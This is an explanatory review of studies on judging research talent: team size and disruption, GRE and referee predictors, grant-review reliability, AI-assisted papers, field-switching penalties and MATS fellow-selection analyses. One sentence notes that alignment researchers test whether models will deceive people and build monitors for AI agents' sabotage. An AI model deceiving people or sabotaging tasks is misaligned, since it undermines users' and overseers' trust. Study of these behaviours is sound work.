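A fairer test compares papers with equally long reference lists. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026), a reply co-written by the original study's first author, does this. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, those by teams were more likely than solo papers to be in the bottom 5% on D, especially if they had ten or more authors. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing work, but it is weaker evidence that small teams disrupt more. Large teams write more of the highly cited papers, which tend to have extreme scores in both directions, so large teams could also be overrepresented at the top. Lin and colleagues don't report whether they are among papers with equally long lists.

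### A rival index

Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which is the average of D calculated against each reference separately. The new index rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested how well it picked out work recognised by the Nobel Prize and five other honours or lists of breakthroughs. Its AUC was between 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.26 to 0.79 for the standard index.

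The new index may do well on this test largely because it gives higher scores to highly cited papers. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has only 100, all from papers that also cite the newer one. That pattern ought to count as development, but the score for this reference is (900 − 100)/1,000, or 0.8. Lin and colleagues show that a reference cannot produce a negative score if it has fewer than half as many citations as the paper being judged. A highly cited paper with many rarely cited references will therefore almost always look disruptive.

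The Bose–Einstein paper scores −0.55 on the standard index in their data and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that score negative on the standard index, 106 score positive on the new one. Large teams get more citations, so the rise in the new index with team size may partly reflect those extra citations.

The best-supported finding is that large teams more often write papers that build closely on earlier work. The claim that small teams are more disruptive is less secure. Huang and Xie cite a 2025 analysis by Petersen and colleagues, who found that the link between team size and disruption largely disappeared once they adjusted for numbers of references and citations. Huang and Xie's own claim that large teams are more disruptive depends on a biased deletion test and a doubtful index. None of this evidence justifies preferring a candidate for having worked in small or large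 teams.

### Inferring one person's contribution from many teams

People who work in several different teams leave more evidence about what each of them adds. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, used this to estimate an individual score for each researcher and inventor from 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents. In their model, a team's expected impact is a kind of average of its members' scores:

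impact = β × [(a₁^ρ + a₂^ρ + … + aₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the members' scores and β is a bonus that depends on the size of the team. The exponent ρ determines whose score matters most. If ρ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. A very high ρ makes the team as good as its best member, and a very low one makes it as good as its weakest.

The best-fitting ρ was typically near −1, which gives the harmonic mean. For two people, this is 2/(1/a₁ + 1/a₂), which is closer to the lower score. Scores of 30 and 10, for example, have an ordinary average of 20 but a harmonic mean of 15.

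Suppose, leaving aside the team bonus, that papers by Ana and Ben average 15 citations, those by Ana and Cleo 20, and those by Ben and Cleo 12. The only scores that fit all three averages are 30 for Ana, 10 for Ben and 15 for Cleo. If Ana and Ben had written only with each other, no calculation could separate their scores. Many doctoral students are in this position because all their papers are with the same adviser.

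To see what the formula implies for pairing people, suppose an institute has two researchers with scores of 30 and two with scores of 10, and each pair writes one paper.

| | First pair | Second pair | Total impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong with strong, weak with weak | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Strong with weak, twice | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The first arrangement produces a third more impact than the second, and a team bonus would raise both totals by the same proportion. In a mixed pair, the bonus would have to double the paper's impact to match what the stronger researcher could expect alone. Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that, in every field, people with similar scores tend to work together.

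This is a weak reason to keep beginners away from strong researchers. The teams were not assigned at random, and a senior scientist may give a student a small, safe project and keep the ambitious one for a collaboration with equals. The formula would then attribute the effect of the project choice to the student. It also leaves out what the weaker partner learns, and researchers who coauthor with top scientists early in their careers seem to do better for years afterwards.

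### How physicists' collaborations change

Scores like these don't account for how researchers change collaborators as their careers develop. In *Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics*, She, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) followed the collaborations of 35,708 physicists from the fifth to the 15th year after their first paper. They measured how many coauthors each person had and the network's clustering, which is the share of possible pairs among those coauthors who had written together. Five coauthors form ten possible pairs, so if four of those pairs have written together, the clustering is 0.4. The researchers adjusted both measures for how much the person had published.

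She and her colleagues sorted the physicists into ten groups according to how these two measures changed. The most successful group began with loosely connected coauthors, then quickly built a tighter network while adding new people. Its members had the most papers, the most citations per paper and the best chance of becoming a principal investigator, which the study defined as someone with at least three papers as last author. In many laboratory sciences, the last author is the head of the lab.

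Physicists whose coauthor networks grew consistently had more citations per paper. But among those whose networks were becoming looser, the ones who added fewer coauthors than expected published more and were more likely to become principal investigators.

Success may well have caused the changes in the networks. A physicist who gets a permanent job in year nine will hire students and postdocs, who write papers with each other as well as with their boss, so the promotion makes the network larger and more tightly connected. Staff numbers explain much of the productivity of professors at elite universities, and they could produce this pattern too.

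The method also favours finding differences in success, because the researchers formed groups from the network data alone but kept a split only if the two halves differed significantly in at least one career outcome. Everyone in the sample had a career of at least 15 years, and the study excluded anyone who became a principal investigator within five years. At most, the results suggest that a young researcher should meet people from several groups before building a team. They can't help someone judging applicants, because the pattern takes ten years to appear.

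### Early solo and first-author papers

The studies described here don't test whether early papers without the adviser, which might seem the best evidence of independent ability, predict later success better than joint ones. There are reasonable arguments on both sides.

A solo paper makes it clear who did the work, although an adviser may have suggested the problem or corrected the drafts. Few beginners have more than one solo paper, and a single paper is a poor guide to a researcher's Q. One solo paper is therefore not clearly better evidence than three joint papers to which the candidate contributed heavily.

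First authorship is more common and often means that the person did most of the work. But in fields that list authors alphabetically, it may only reflect where the person's surname falls in the alphabet. She and colleagues excluded papers with alphabetical author lists for this reason when identifying principal investigators. Counting first-author papers can be useful within a field that orders names by contribution, but it is a poor way to compare an experimental physicist with a mathematician.

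A joint paper can be more informative if the selector knows how the coauthor's other work has done. Suppose a student and an adviser write a paper with 15 citations. Ahmadpoor and Jones's formula, again without the team bonus, implies a score of 10 for the student if the adviser's score is 30, and 30 if the adviser's score is 10. One paper is far too noisy a measure to give reliable scores, but a good paper written with an obscure adviser may be better evidence of a student's ability than an equally good one written with a famous adviser.

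## How well selectors predict performance from applications

Selectors usually have to judge applicants before they have a long publication record. Applicants to doctoral programmes often have no papers, so committees rely on test scores, grades, research experience, reference letters and interviews. Funding panels can read an applicant's past papers, but they mainly score a plan for future work. Several studies have compared both kinds of judgement with what applicants later produced, although most could follow only those who were selected.

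### Test scores, grades and letters

Many American graduate schools have used the GRE, a standardised test of mathematics, verbal reasoning and writing. In *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017) checked whether GRE scores, undergraduate grades, research experience, referees' ratings and interviews predicted research output. They studied 280 students who began biomedical doctorates at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. By July 2016, 50 had at least three first-author papers from their doctoral work, 151 had one or two, and 79 had none.

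The most and least productive students had similar GRE scores, undergraduate grades, months of research experience and interview ratings. Only the referees' ratings differed. Each applicant had three referees, typically former research supervisors, who rated them on a five-point scale from "exceptional" to "below average". The 78 students with the best ratings (at least two "exceptional" and one "outstanding") published an average of 1.92 first-author papers, compared with 1.15 for the 62 students whose ratings averaged "outstanding".

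The study tested seven measures, counting the GRE's three sections separately. The chance that at least one of them would show a pattern this strong by luck is about 4%, so the result is probably real. Still, the ratings are a modest guide to individuals. Based on the published averages and spreads, a random student in the best-rated group would have published more than a random student in the other group roughly 65% of the time. The ratings did not predict who finished the doctorate or how long it took.

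Referees may do better than interviewers because they have watched the applicant work for months, while each interview lasted 30 minutes. But the university used the interviews to decide whom to admit, so most people who interviewed badly are missing from the data. More research experience made no detectable difference, but nearly all the students had substantial experience, so the study can't show whether some is better than none.

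*The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) covers 683 biomedical graduate students who entered Vanderbilt University between 2003 and 2011, and analyses the 495 with complete application data. GRE scores did not predict who passed the qualifying exam, finished the doctorate or won a grant. Nor did they predict how long students took to finish, how many conference presentations they gave or how many first-author papers they published.

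The test did predict coursework grades. Students who scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics had first-semester grades 0.29 standard deviations higher, or 0.16 higher after adjusting for the rest of the application. Undergraduate grades predicted coursework grades better, and students whose undergraduate grades were one standard deviation higher were five percentage points more likely to finish the doctorate. Neither the test nor undergraduate grades predicted the number of papers. The paper counts came from an exit survey of 271 graduates, so they exclude students who quit.

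Economics departments have longer records of how applicants turned out. *What Does Performance in Graduate School Predict?* (Athey, Katz and colleagues, 2007) covers 1,029 students who entered five leading American programmes in the 1990s, and uses first jobs instead of papers as the outcome. About 74% finished the doctorate, and 20% of all entrants got a job in a top-20 economics department.

| Difference between students | Chance of finishing | Chance of a top-20 job |
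|---|---|---|
| First-year grades 20 percentiles higher in both core subjects | 12 points higher | 9.5 points higher |
| Ranked 30 places higher by the admissions committee | 4.5 points higher | No detectable difference |

The link between grades and finishing is partly automatic, because students who fail their first-year exams have to leave. Among students whose grades were high enough that they were unlikely to fail, the link was about half as strong. First-year grades were also linked to students' first jobs, so a year of coursework gave information about their prospects that the committee's ranking of the applications had not. But first-year grades, test scores and background together accounted for only 6% of the variation in the rank of those jobs.

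### Why useful predictors can look useless

All these studies have the problem of range restriction, because committees mostly admit people with high scores. If a committee selects on the score alone, the correlation among the people it admits is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of admitted students' scores divided by that of all applicants' scores. The formula assumes that selection narrows the range of scores but doesn't change how widely outcomes vary among people with the same score.

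Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.5 with later output among all applicants, and the admitted students' scores have 40% of the original spread. The top of the formula is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, and the bottom is the square root of 1 − 0.25 + 0.04, or about 0.89. The correlation among admitted students is then about 0.22, and the share of variation the test accounts for falls from 25% to 5%. This much restriction is realistic for a very selective programme, since admitting the top 10% on a bell-shaped score would leave about 40% of the spread.

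The North Carolina students varied more than that. GRE percentiles for all test takers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, which gives a standard deviation of about 29. The students' mathematics percentiles had a standard deviation of 17.5, or 60% as much. With the range restricted that much, a correlation of 0.5 among all test takers would fall to 0.33, which a study of 280 people should detect easily. A correlation of 0.2 would fall to 0.12, which the study could easily have missed. By this calculation, range restriction could hide a weak link between the GRE and research output but probably not a strong one.

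Real committees can hide more of a test's predictive value than the formula suggests, because they accept a weakness in one part of an application if another part is strong. Suppose applicants score 0, 1 or 2 on a test and 0, 1 or 2 on their letters, with every combination equally common, and the total equals the number of papers they will write. Among all applicants, each extra test point goes with one extra paper on average. If the committee admits only people with a total of at least 3, everyone admitted with a test score of 1 has a 2 for letters and will write three papers. Those with a test score of 2 have a 1 or a 2 for letters and will average 3.5 papers, so the extra test point seems to be worth only half a paper.

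Athey and colleagues warn that this may explain why GRE scores predicted so little about jobs in their data. They point to Krueger and Wu (1998), *Forecasting Successful Economics Graduate Students*, which studied everyone who applied to one top economics department, including people it rejected. GRE scores, referees' assessments and the committee's own ratings all predicted job placement. The committee's ratings may have been partly self-fulfilling, because highly rated applicants could attend the department and benefit from its name and teaching.

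*Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* makes the same criticism of the Vanderbilt study and others like it. In one of these studies, men who dropped out of science doctorates had averaged 742 out of 800 on the GRE mathematics section, and those who finished had averaged 723. Both averages are high, so we can't use the comparison to judge applicants with low scores.

Range restriction is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. At Vanderbilt, GRE scores predicted first-semester grades among the same selected students, so the scores varied enough to predict at least one outcome. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) examined a Vanderbilt programme that did not consider GRE scores when admitting students. Their scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile and still showed no link with success. However, *Performance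 measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences* gives the size of that sample as 28, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant. The same paper cites a study of 1,753 people in which GRE scores and undergraduate grades did help predict publications.

The GRE is therefore probably a weak predictor of research output among all applicants, and close to useless for choosing among those a selective programme would seriously consider. Relying on it at that stage also puts some groups at a disadvantage. In North Carolina, men scored higher than women in mathematics, and white and Asian students scored higher than students from under-represented minorities, although the scores did not predict papers.

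Range restriction could also have hidden some predictive value in undergraduate grades, interviews and the economics committees' rankings. The referees' ratings predicted papers despite this restriction, so they may be more informative among all applicants than among the students who got in.

### How far reviewers agree

A panel's scores can't predict much if they depend mainly on who happened to read the application. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the NIH's review process, with 43 reviewers assessing 25 real applications for R01 grants. The estimated correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same application was zero, with a margin of error reaching up to 0.14. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), a university news article, quotes a team member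 explaining that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score.

Discussion increased agreement within review panels but did not produce agreement between them. In slides on the team's earlier work, Carnes and Pier (2017) report that agreement among reviewers on the same panel rose from 0.08 before their meeting to 0.67 after it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between different panels was −0.05 after the meetings. A unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

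All 25 applications had won funding, so this is another case of range restriction. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed that estimates of zero agreement between reviewers are likely when a study includes only the best proposals, even if reviewers agree reasonably well about proposals in general. They estimated a reliability above 0.6 using the full range of applications to two funders, including 2,076 to the NIH. That figure is probably for the average of about three reviewers' scores, because the earlier studies they list found correlations of 0.14 to 0.41 between two individual reviewers when the range was unrestricted.

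Averaging helps because reviewers' individual quirks partly cancel out. If the correlation between two reviewers is r, the reliability of an average of n reviewers is

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The table applies this to a correlation of 0.26, the figure for 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. The last column shows the share of the best tenth of proposals that would win if the funder took the top tenth by score. These shares are based on a bell-shaped distribution of scores, and the "best" proposals are those that a very large number of reviewers would rate highest.

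| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability of the average | Best tenth that would win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 48% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 59% |
| 12 | 0.81 | 69% |

A typical panel of three reviewers would reject about half of the best proposals, while a lottery would reject 90% of them. Doubling the number of reviewers to six would save about one in nine. The extra reviews may be worthwhile for a five-year grant but not for a small fellowship.

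Reviewers seem to agree more easily on which applications to reject than on which to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81% to 82% of the time for poorer applications and 33% to 35% of the time for the top ones. Part of this difference could arise by chance, because if reviewers judge most applications unfundable, two of them will often both say no to the same one.

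Restricted samples don't account for all the disagreement either. In one study, 412 scientists each reviewed three proposals from a set of 48 R01 proposals, half of which had failed to win funding. Agreement was low on every criterion in the NIH's official scoring system. There is also no obvious way to increase agreement. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders to see whether agreement was associated with reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity, among other factors. Several factors were, but most of the effects were small.

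Some disagreement between reviewers is useful. *Registered report protocol*, the published plan for the Norwegian study, points out that funders may choose reviewers for their different expertise. A statistician and a biologist who give a proposal different scores may each be right about the part they understand.

### Do better scores lead to better research?

Researchers compared review panels' scores with the resulting papers for 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Scores are percentiles, and 0 is the best. Scores one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, were associated with 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations. This comparison is between grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, from applicants with similar publication records, experience, past grants and institutions. Panels therefore learned something from the proposals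 that they could not have learned from a CV.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Among these, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. Its AUC for identifying grants with more citations than the median was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% received no citations.

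Both results can be true because grants vary so much. Across the full set, the average grant's papers had 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 44 citations, or less than 8% of a standard deviation. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 and an R² of about 0.6%, close to what Fang and colleagues found. A 15% difference in the average can matter a lot to a funder that backs thousands of projects, but an applicant who loses by a few points learns almost nothing about the proposal's quality.

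The 1% figure probably understates how well panels predict performance. Fang and colleagues could not adjust citations for the year of the grant, and some of the variation comes from differences between years and fields that reviewers shouldn't be expected to predict. They also left out all the weaker funded grants, and neither analysis includes proposals that the NIH rejected.

Fang and colleagues suggest that panels identify the top 20% of proposals and that the NIH then choose among them at random or by its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one type of grant. A lottery would save reviewers' time, but a random choice within the top 20% would lose some information about the best proposals. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, grants with scores of 0 to 2 received significantly more citations than the rest. In the full data, grants scored near 0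 produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% by citations than similar grants scored near 10. Such papers are so rare that this difference equals the average number per grant. Funding the few outstanding proposals directly and choosing among the others by lottery would keep most of this benefit.

### What a paper shows when AI helped write it

The studies of admissions and grant review use applications from before AI could write a convincing paper. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined what changed when researchers began to use AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post online themselves) from January 2018 to June 2024 and estimated which ones AI had helped to write, based on the wording of the abstracts. They then compared each author's output before and after the first such paper with the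 output of similar authors who had none.

Authors who started using AI then posted 36% more papers in the repository for physics, mathematics and computing, 53% more in biology and 60% more in the social sciences. The increase ranged from 24% for physical scientists with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89% for biologists with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably save the most time when they don't have to write in a second language.

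These figures may overstate the effect of AI. The study counted researchers as AI users from their first paper that looked AI-assisted, and researchers entering a productive period post more papers that could be flagged. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

They also found that polished writing had become a misleading sign of quality. Among papers with no sign of AI use, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. A selector who treats sophisticated prose as a sign of careful research would therefore be misled by the papers whose prose AI had improved most.

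The data end in mid-2024, so they cover only early models that helped mostly with writing. AI now does much more of the research itself. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) writes that within about six months, mathematicians went from believing that AI could not do research-level mathematics to accepting that it can solve many research problems. Harlev, a doctoral student, asks hiring committees to say in this year's job advertisements which kinds of work they will reward, so that applicants know what to work on.

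In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow quotes a proposal from a group of theoretical computer science faculty. They want hiring committees to consider at most three works produced since July 2026, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand this work, for example through blackboard explanations or longer technical interviews.

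Limits of this kind already exist elsewhere. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the main German and Dutch research funders judge applicants' records on a few papers, and that every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three. But only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for had the same rule.

Limiting applicants to three papers removes the reward for publishing many weak papers, but publishing a lot still helps. Suppose two researchers have the same Q, and one submits the best three of four papers while the other submits the best three of 12. With the amount of luck that Sinatra and colleagues estimated for physics, the second researcher's three papers will typically have more than twice as many citations. If AI helps a candidate write 12 papers instead of four, the candidate will therefore look better even if their average paper is no better. Judging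 the papers by reading them instead of by their citations would reduce this problem but not remove it, because luck also affects how good each paper is.

Testing a candidate's understanding checks more directly who did the work. Nobody yet knows how well such tests predict later research. The interviews in North Carolina did not predict papers, but they were short general conversations with applicants to a doctoral programme, so that result may not apply to an hour of detailed questions about a candidate's own proof. Such questions would expose someone who can't explain the proof, though they might not distinguish a person who had the main idea from one who studied an AI model's idea carefully.

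Fortnow supports the proposal but doubts that AI-use statements and reference letters are reliable evidence of a candidate's contribution. Authors often disclose how they used AI, but once committees start judging people by these statements, authors will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Letters are also becoming harder to interpret. Referees in computer science already tend to write the most positive letter they can without lying, and many letters now seem to be AI-generated.

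That is a serious loss, because referees' judgements were the only part of the application that predicted papers in the North Carolina study. But the study tested ratings referees chose from a short list, not the text of their letters. AI can write a glowing letter about anyone, but the referee still has to decide whether to rate the applicant "exceptional" or "outstanding". A selector could ask each referee to compare the applicant with named people the referee has supervised, and to say which ideas in a paper were the applicant's own. Referees could still exaggerate, but specific claims are easier to check in an interview than general praise.

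Selectors can also gather new evidence by giving applicants a trial period of supervised work before making a longer commitment. The economics students' first-year grades suggest that such a trial can reveal what an application does not, although exams are a poor substitute for research. A supervisor who works with someone for several weeks can see which problems they choose, how they check an AI model's output and what they do when it is wrong.

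## Judging promise in alignment research

Some organisations in AI alignment already use supervised trials of this kind. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a fellowship, places about 120 new researchers with about 100 mentors in each cohort. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the autumn programme lasts ten weeks, and mentors come from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and nonprofits such as Redwood Research.

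Some alignment researchers study the internal computations behind a model's answers. Others test whether a model will deceive people when it has a reason to, or build systems that monitor AI agents for sabotage. Alignment researchers work under different conditions from the physicists, biologists and economists in most studies of productivity, so several findings are harder to apply to them.

### How the field differs

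Newcomers to alignment research have few papers, so the findings on persistent output and on Q are harder to apply to them. Kwiek and Szymula's early records began in the fifth year of publishing, and even three papers give only a rough estimate of Q. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, 14% of the 87 fellows in the ninth cohort had a publication about six months after the programme. Most members of earlier cohorts had published, but typically only one or two papers. In MATS's retrospective on its spring 2024 extension, many fellows said this extra period of research was often the only time they produced work that outsiders could assess.

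Many alignment researchers work in companies and nonprofits, so the findings on prestige are hard to apply to them. Faculty hiring records can be used to rank universities, but not Anthropic or Redwood Research. Professors at elite departments probably publish more partly because they have more students and postdocs, and alignment researchers may benefit similarly from a company that gives them engineers, computing power and early access to new models. A paper written with that help is weaker evidence of the researcher's own ability than an equally good paper written without it. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that outsiders cannot study how leading companies build safety methods into their products.

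Alignment results often appear as forum posts, code or internal reports. Citation databases leave out most of this work, which weakens the findings that depend on citations, including those on hot streaks, early coauthors and disruption. Suppose one researcher publishes four papers in two years, each with a few citations, while another spends those years building a system that a company uses to monitor all its AI agents but never describes in public. A database would show four papers for the first researcher and nothing for the second. Ibrahim and Zaki's measure of programmers' impact doesn't use citations, but it also needs long records.

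Alignment research has no settled measure of success, so any figure for how well selectors predict success applies only to the outcome used to measure it. Researchers can disagree even about whether a famous result helped. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Some see it as an important safety advance, while others think it did harm by making powerful AI systems commercially useful sooner. Counting citations to a paper on the method can't settle that disagreement.

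Measures of success also correlate weakly within MATS. Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers score it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares those scores with mentors' ratings of the same fellows. The correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. The scores were also almost unrelated to whether a fellow later published. A selection method that predicts good research plans may therefore not predict high mentor ratings or publication.

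Many people enter alignment research from other fields. MATS tells applicants that they don't need experience in machine learning, and that many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research and security studies. Most findings on stable productivity and impact come from studies of people who stayed in one discipline, so these findings may not apply to someone whose best papers are in another field.

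### The cost of changing fields

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, studied what happens to researchers' impact when they move away from their earlier work. They compared the journals that each paper cited with the journals its author had cited over the previous three years. If each set of references is an arrow in a space with one dimension per journal, then

pivot size = 1 − cos θ

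where θ is the angle between the two arrows. Suppose a physicist's recent papers cite journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times. A new paper with 40 references, all to journal B, has a pivot size of 0.2. A paper that cites only journals the physicist has never cited before has a pivot size of 1.

Hill and colleagues studied 37 million papers published between 1970 and 2020. The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less likely their paper was to be among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Patents showed the same pattern.

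In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version objected to using journals instead of fields and suggested that a pivot's rewards might come at a different time. Hill and colleagues still found a penalty when they replaced 40,225 journals with 154 fields, so the choice of journals doesn't explain the result. Timing is harder to rule out, since papers that bring unfamiliar ideas into a field may take longer to attract citations.

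The penalty might be smaller in a young field, where newcomers compete with people who have only a few years' head start. COVID-19 offers a partial test, because nobody had published on the disease before it appeared. Hill and colleagues collected about 95,500 papers on it from 2020 and found the penalty there too. Scientists who already studied coronaviruses presumably had an advantage, though, and machine-learning researchers may have a similar one in alignment research.

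The comparison with COVID-19 may be too pessimistic. Scientists who turned to the disease in 2020 had only months to learn the subject, while someone entering alignment research can prepare for longer. The main measure also compares a paper only with its author's work from the previous three years, so a physicist who has published on alignment for four years no longer counts as making a large pivot. The measured penalty is therefore mainly for the first papers after a move. Hill and colleagues also found a penalty when they compared each paper with all of its author's earlier work, but this doesn't show how long the penalty lasts.

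Many newcomers would not appear in these data, because Hill and colleagues included only researchers with at least five publications. They also excluded papers with fewer than five references. A recent graduate with one paper has much less expertise and reputation, and far fewer professional contacts, to leave behind than an established scientist.

In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), Xiang, David and colleagues studied people at that earlier stage, using 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's latest degree was in a different field from the programme. Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between fields on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing the words in published abstracts. The average distance moved was 0.305, about the same as from physics to astronomy. The distance from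 psychology to neuroscience was about twice as large.

The average move lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%, after adjustment for grades, test scores and other differences. Students who had changed fields also took longer to finish. At any given time, they were 10.7% less likely to graduate than comparable students (margin of error 1% to 19%). But Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference in how many papers or citations these students had. On the main measure, field-changers were about as likely as others to be in the top fifth of their cohort.

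This suggests that people who change fields early may avoid much of the loss in impact that Hill and colleagues found, but selection could be hiding a penalty. If committees demanded more from applicants who were changing fields, those who got in may have been unusually able in ways the study didn't record. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the true penalties are probably larger. Their publication counts are also rough, because they matched students to papers by name and assumed that the 28.4% of students without a match had no publications.

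The admissions penalty seemed to be about three quarters smaller for applicants with a referee who had published in the new field. The difference was not statistically significant on the study's main measure, but it was on two others. It fits the idea that evidence of real work in the new field can reassure a committee. A small alignment project, with a supervisor who can describe the applicant's part in it, is probably more informative than how far the applicant's degree is from machine learning.

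### The analysis of MATS applications

Direct evidence on selection in this field comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 online analyses dated 10 May 2026. It names no author or publisher, but it uses application forms and confidential ratings that MATS would hold. One of the analyses, *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, also mentions that "Sanyu" had reprocessed old applications, and MATS's staff page says that Sanyu Rajakumar runs its application process. The set is therefore almost certainly an internal evaluation by MATS staff or people working with them, although many of its findings are unflattering to the selection process.

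About 2,200 people applied to the tenth MATS cohort, which began in summer 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, then scored the rest on research, technical and soft skills. About 600 reached the final stage, where mentors reviewed and ranked applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers.

MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that the combined score predicted which applicants at least one mentor or team would rank, with an AUC of 0.82. Much of that accuracy is circular, because MATS used the score to decide who reached the final stage, so most applicants with low scores could not be ranked. Among those who reached it, the AUC was 0.68.

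Predicting mentors' choices is also different from predicting good research. The combined score had a correlation of only 0.05 with performance on a separate work test designed by Anthropic. Only 87 people took that test, so the true correlation among them could plausibly be as high as 0.26. It could be higher still among all applicants, because those 87 had already passed earlier stages. Mentors had not yet rated the tenth cohort's fellows when the analysis appeared, so the evidence on performance during the fellowship comes from earlier cohorts.

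### A coding test that predicted admission

Applicants to MATS's seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts took a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with whether they were admitted and how mentors later rated them.

| Cohort | AUC for predicting admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
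| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 |
| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | 0.02 |

It is unsurprising that the test predicted admission, because reviewers could see the scores. The analysis also gave cheaters a score of zero, which would raise the AUC if MATS rejected them.

Across the three cohorts, the correlation with ratings averages about −0.09, with a margin of error from about −0.23 to 0.06, so a strong positive relationship among fellows is very unlikely. The result is weaker evidence about applicants in general, because selection can hide a test's value, as with the GRE in doctoral admissions, or even make a high score look like a disadvantage.

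The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That is reasonable for choosing among strong applicants, but these data can't show that MATS could safely admit people who don't know how to program.

The result may not apply to later tests either. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), a successful applicant to the next cohort describes a different coding test, which focused on writing ways to evaluate a language model's output. The applicant also took a test of research taste, which involved forming hypotheses and deciding which to follow up. Both tests seem closer to fellows' work, but there is no evidence yet on whether they predict fellows' performance better.

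### How much the whole application predicts

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding score with other predictors in a regression. For the seventh cohort, these were level of education and three counts of skills in the application, one for each depth of experience. For the eighth and ninth cohorts, the analysis added reviewers' scores for independence in research, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety.

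The reported R² values were 0.077, 0.339 and 0.264. According to the analysis, they show that applications explain less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but two of the three are higher than that.

All three are probably too high, because a regression also fits some of the noise in its data. The effect is large when there are many predictors and few people. Nine columns of random numbers would give an average R² of 0.17 in a group of 55 fellows. The usual correction is

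adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

where n is the number of fellows and k the number of predictors. For the ninth cohort, this is 1 − 0.736 × 54/45, or about 0.12.

| Cohort | Fellows | Reported R² | R² expected from random numbers | Adjusted R² | Likely R² for new fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Eighth | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
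| Ninth | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 | −0.04 |

The last column estimates how well each formula would work on people outside the original data. A selector would need to know this, but the analysis did not test its formulas on new fellows. A value below zero means the formula would do worse than predicting the average rating for everyone. Small errors in the weights cause this, even if some predictors contain real information.

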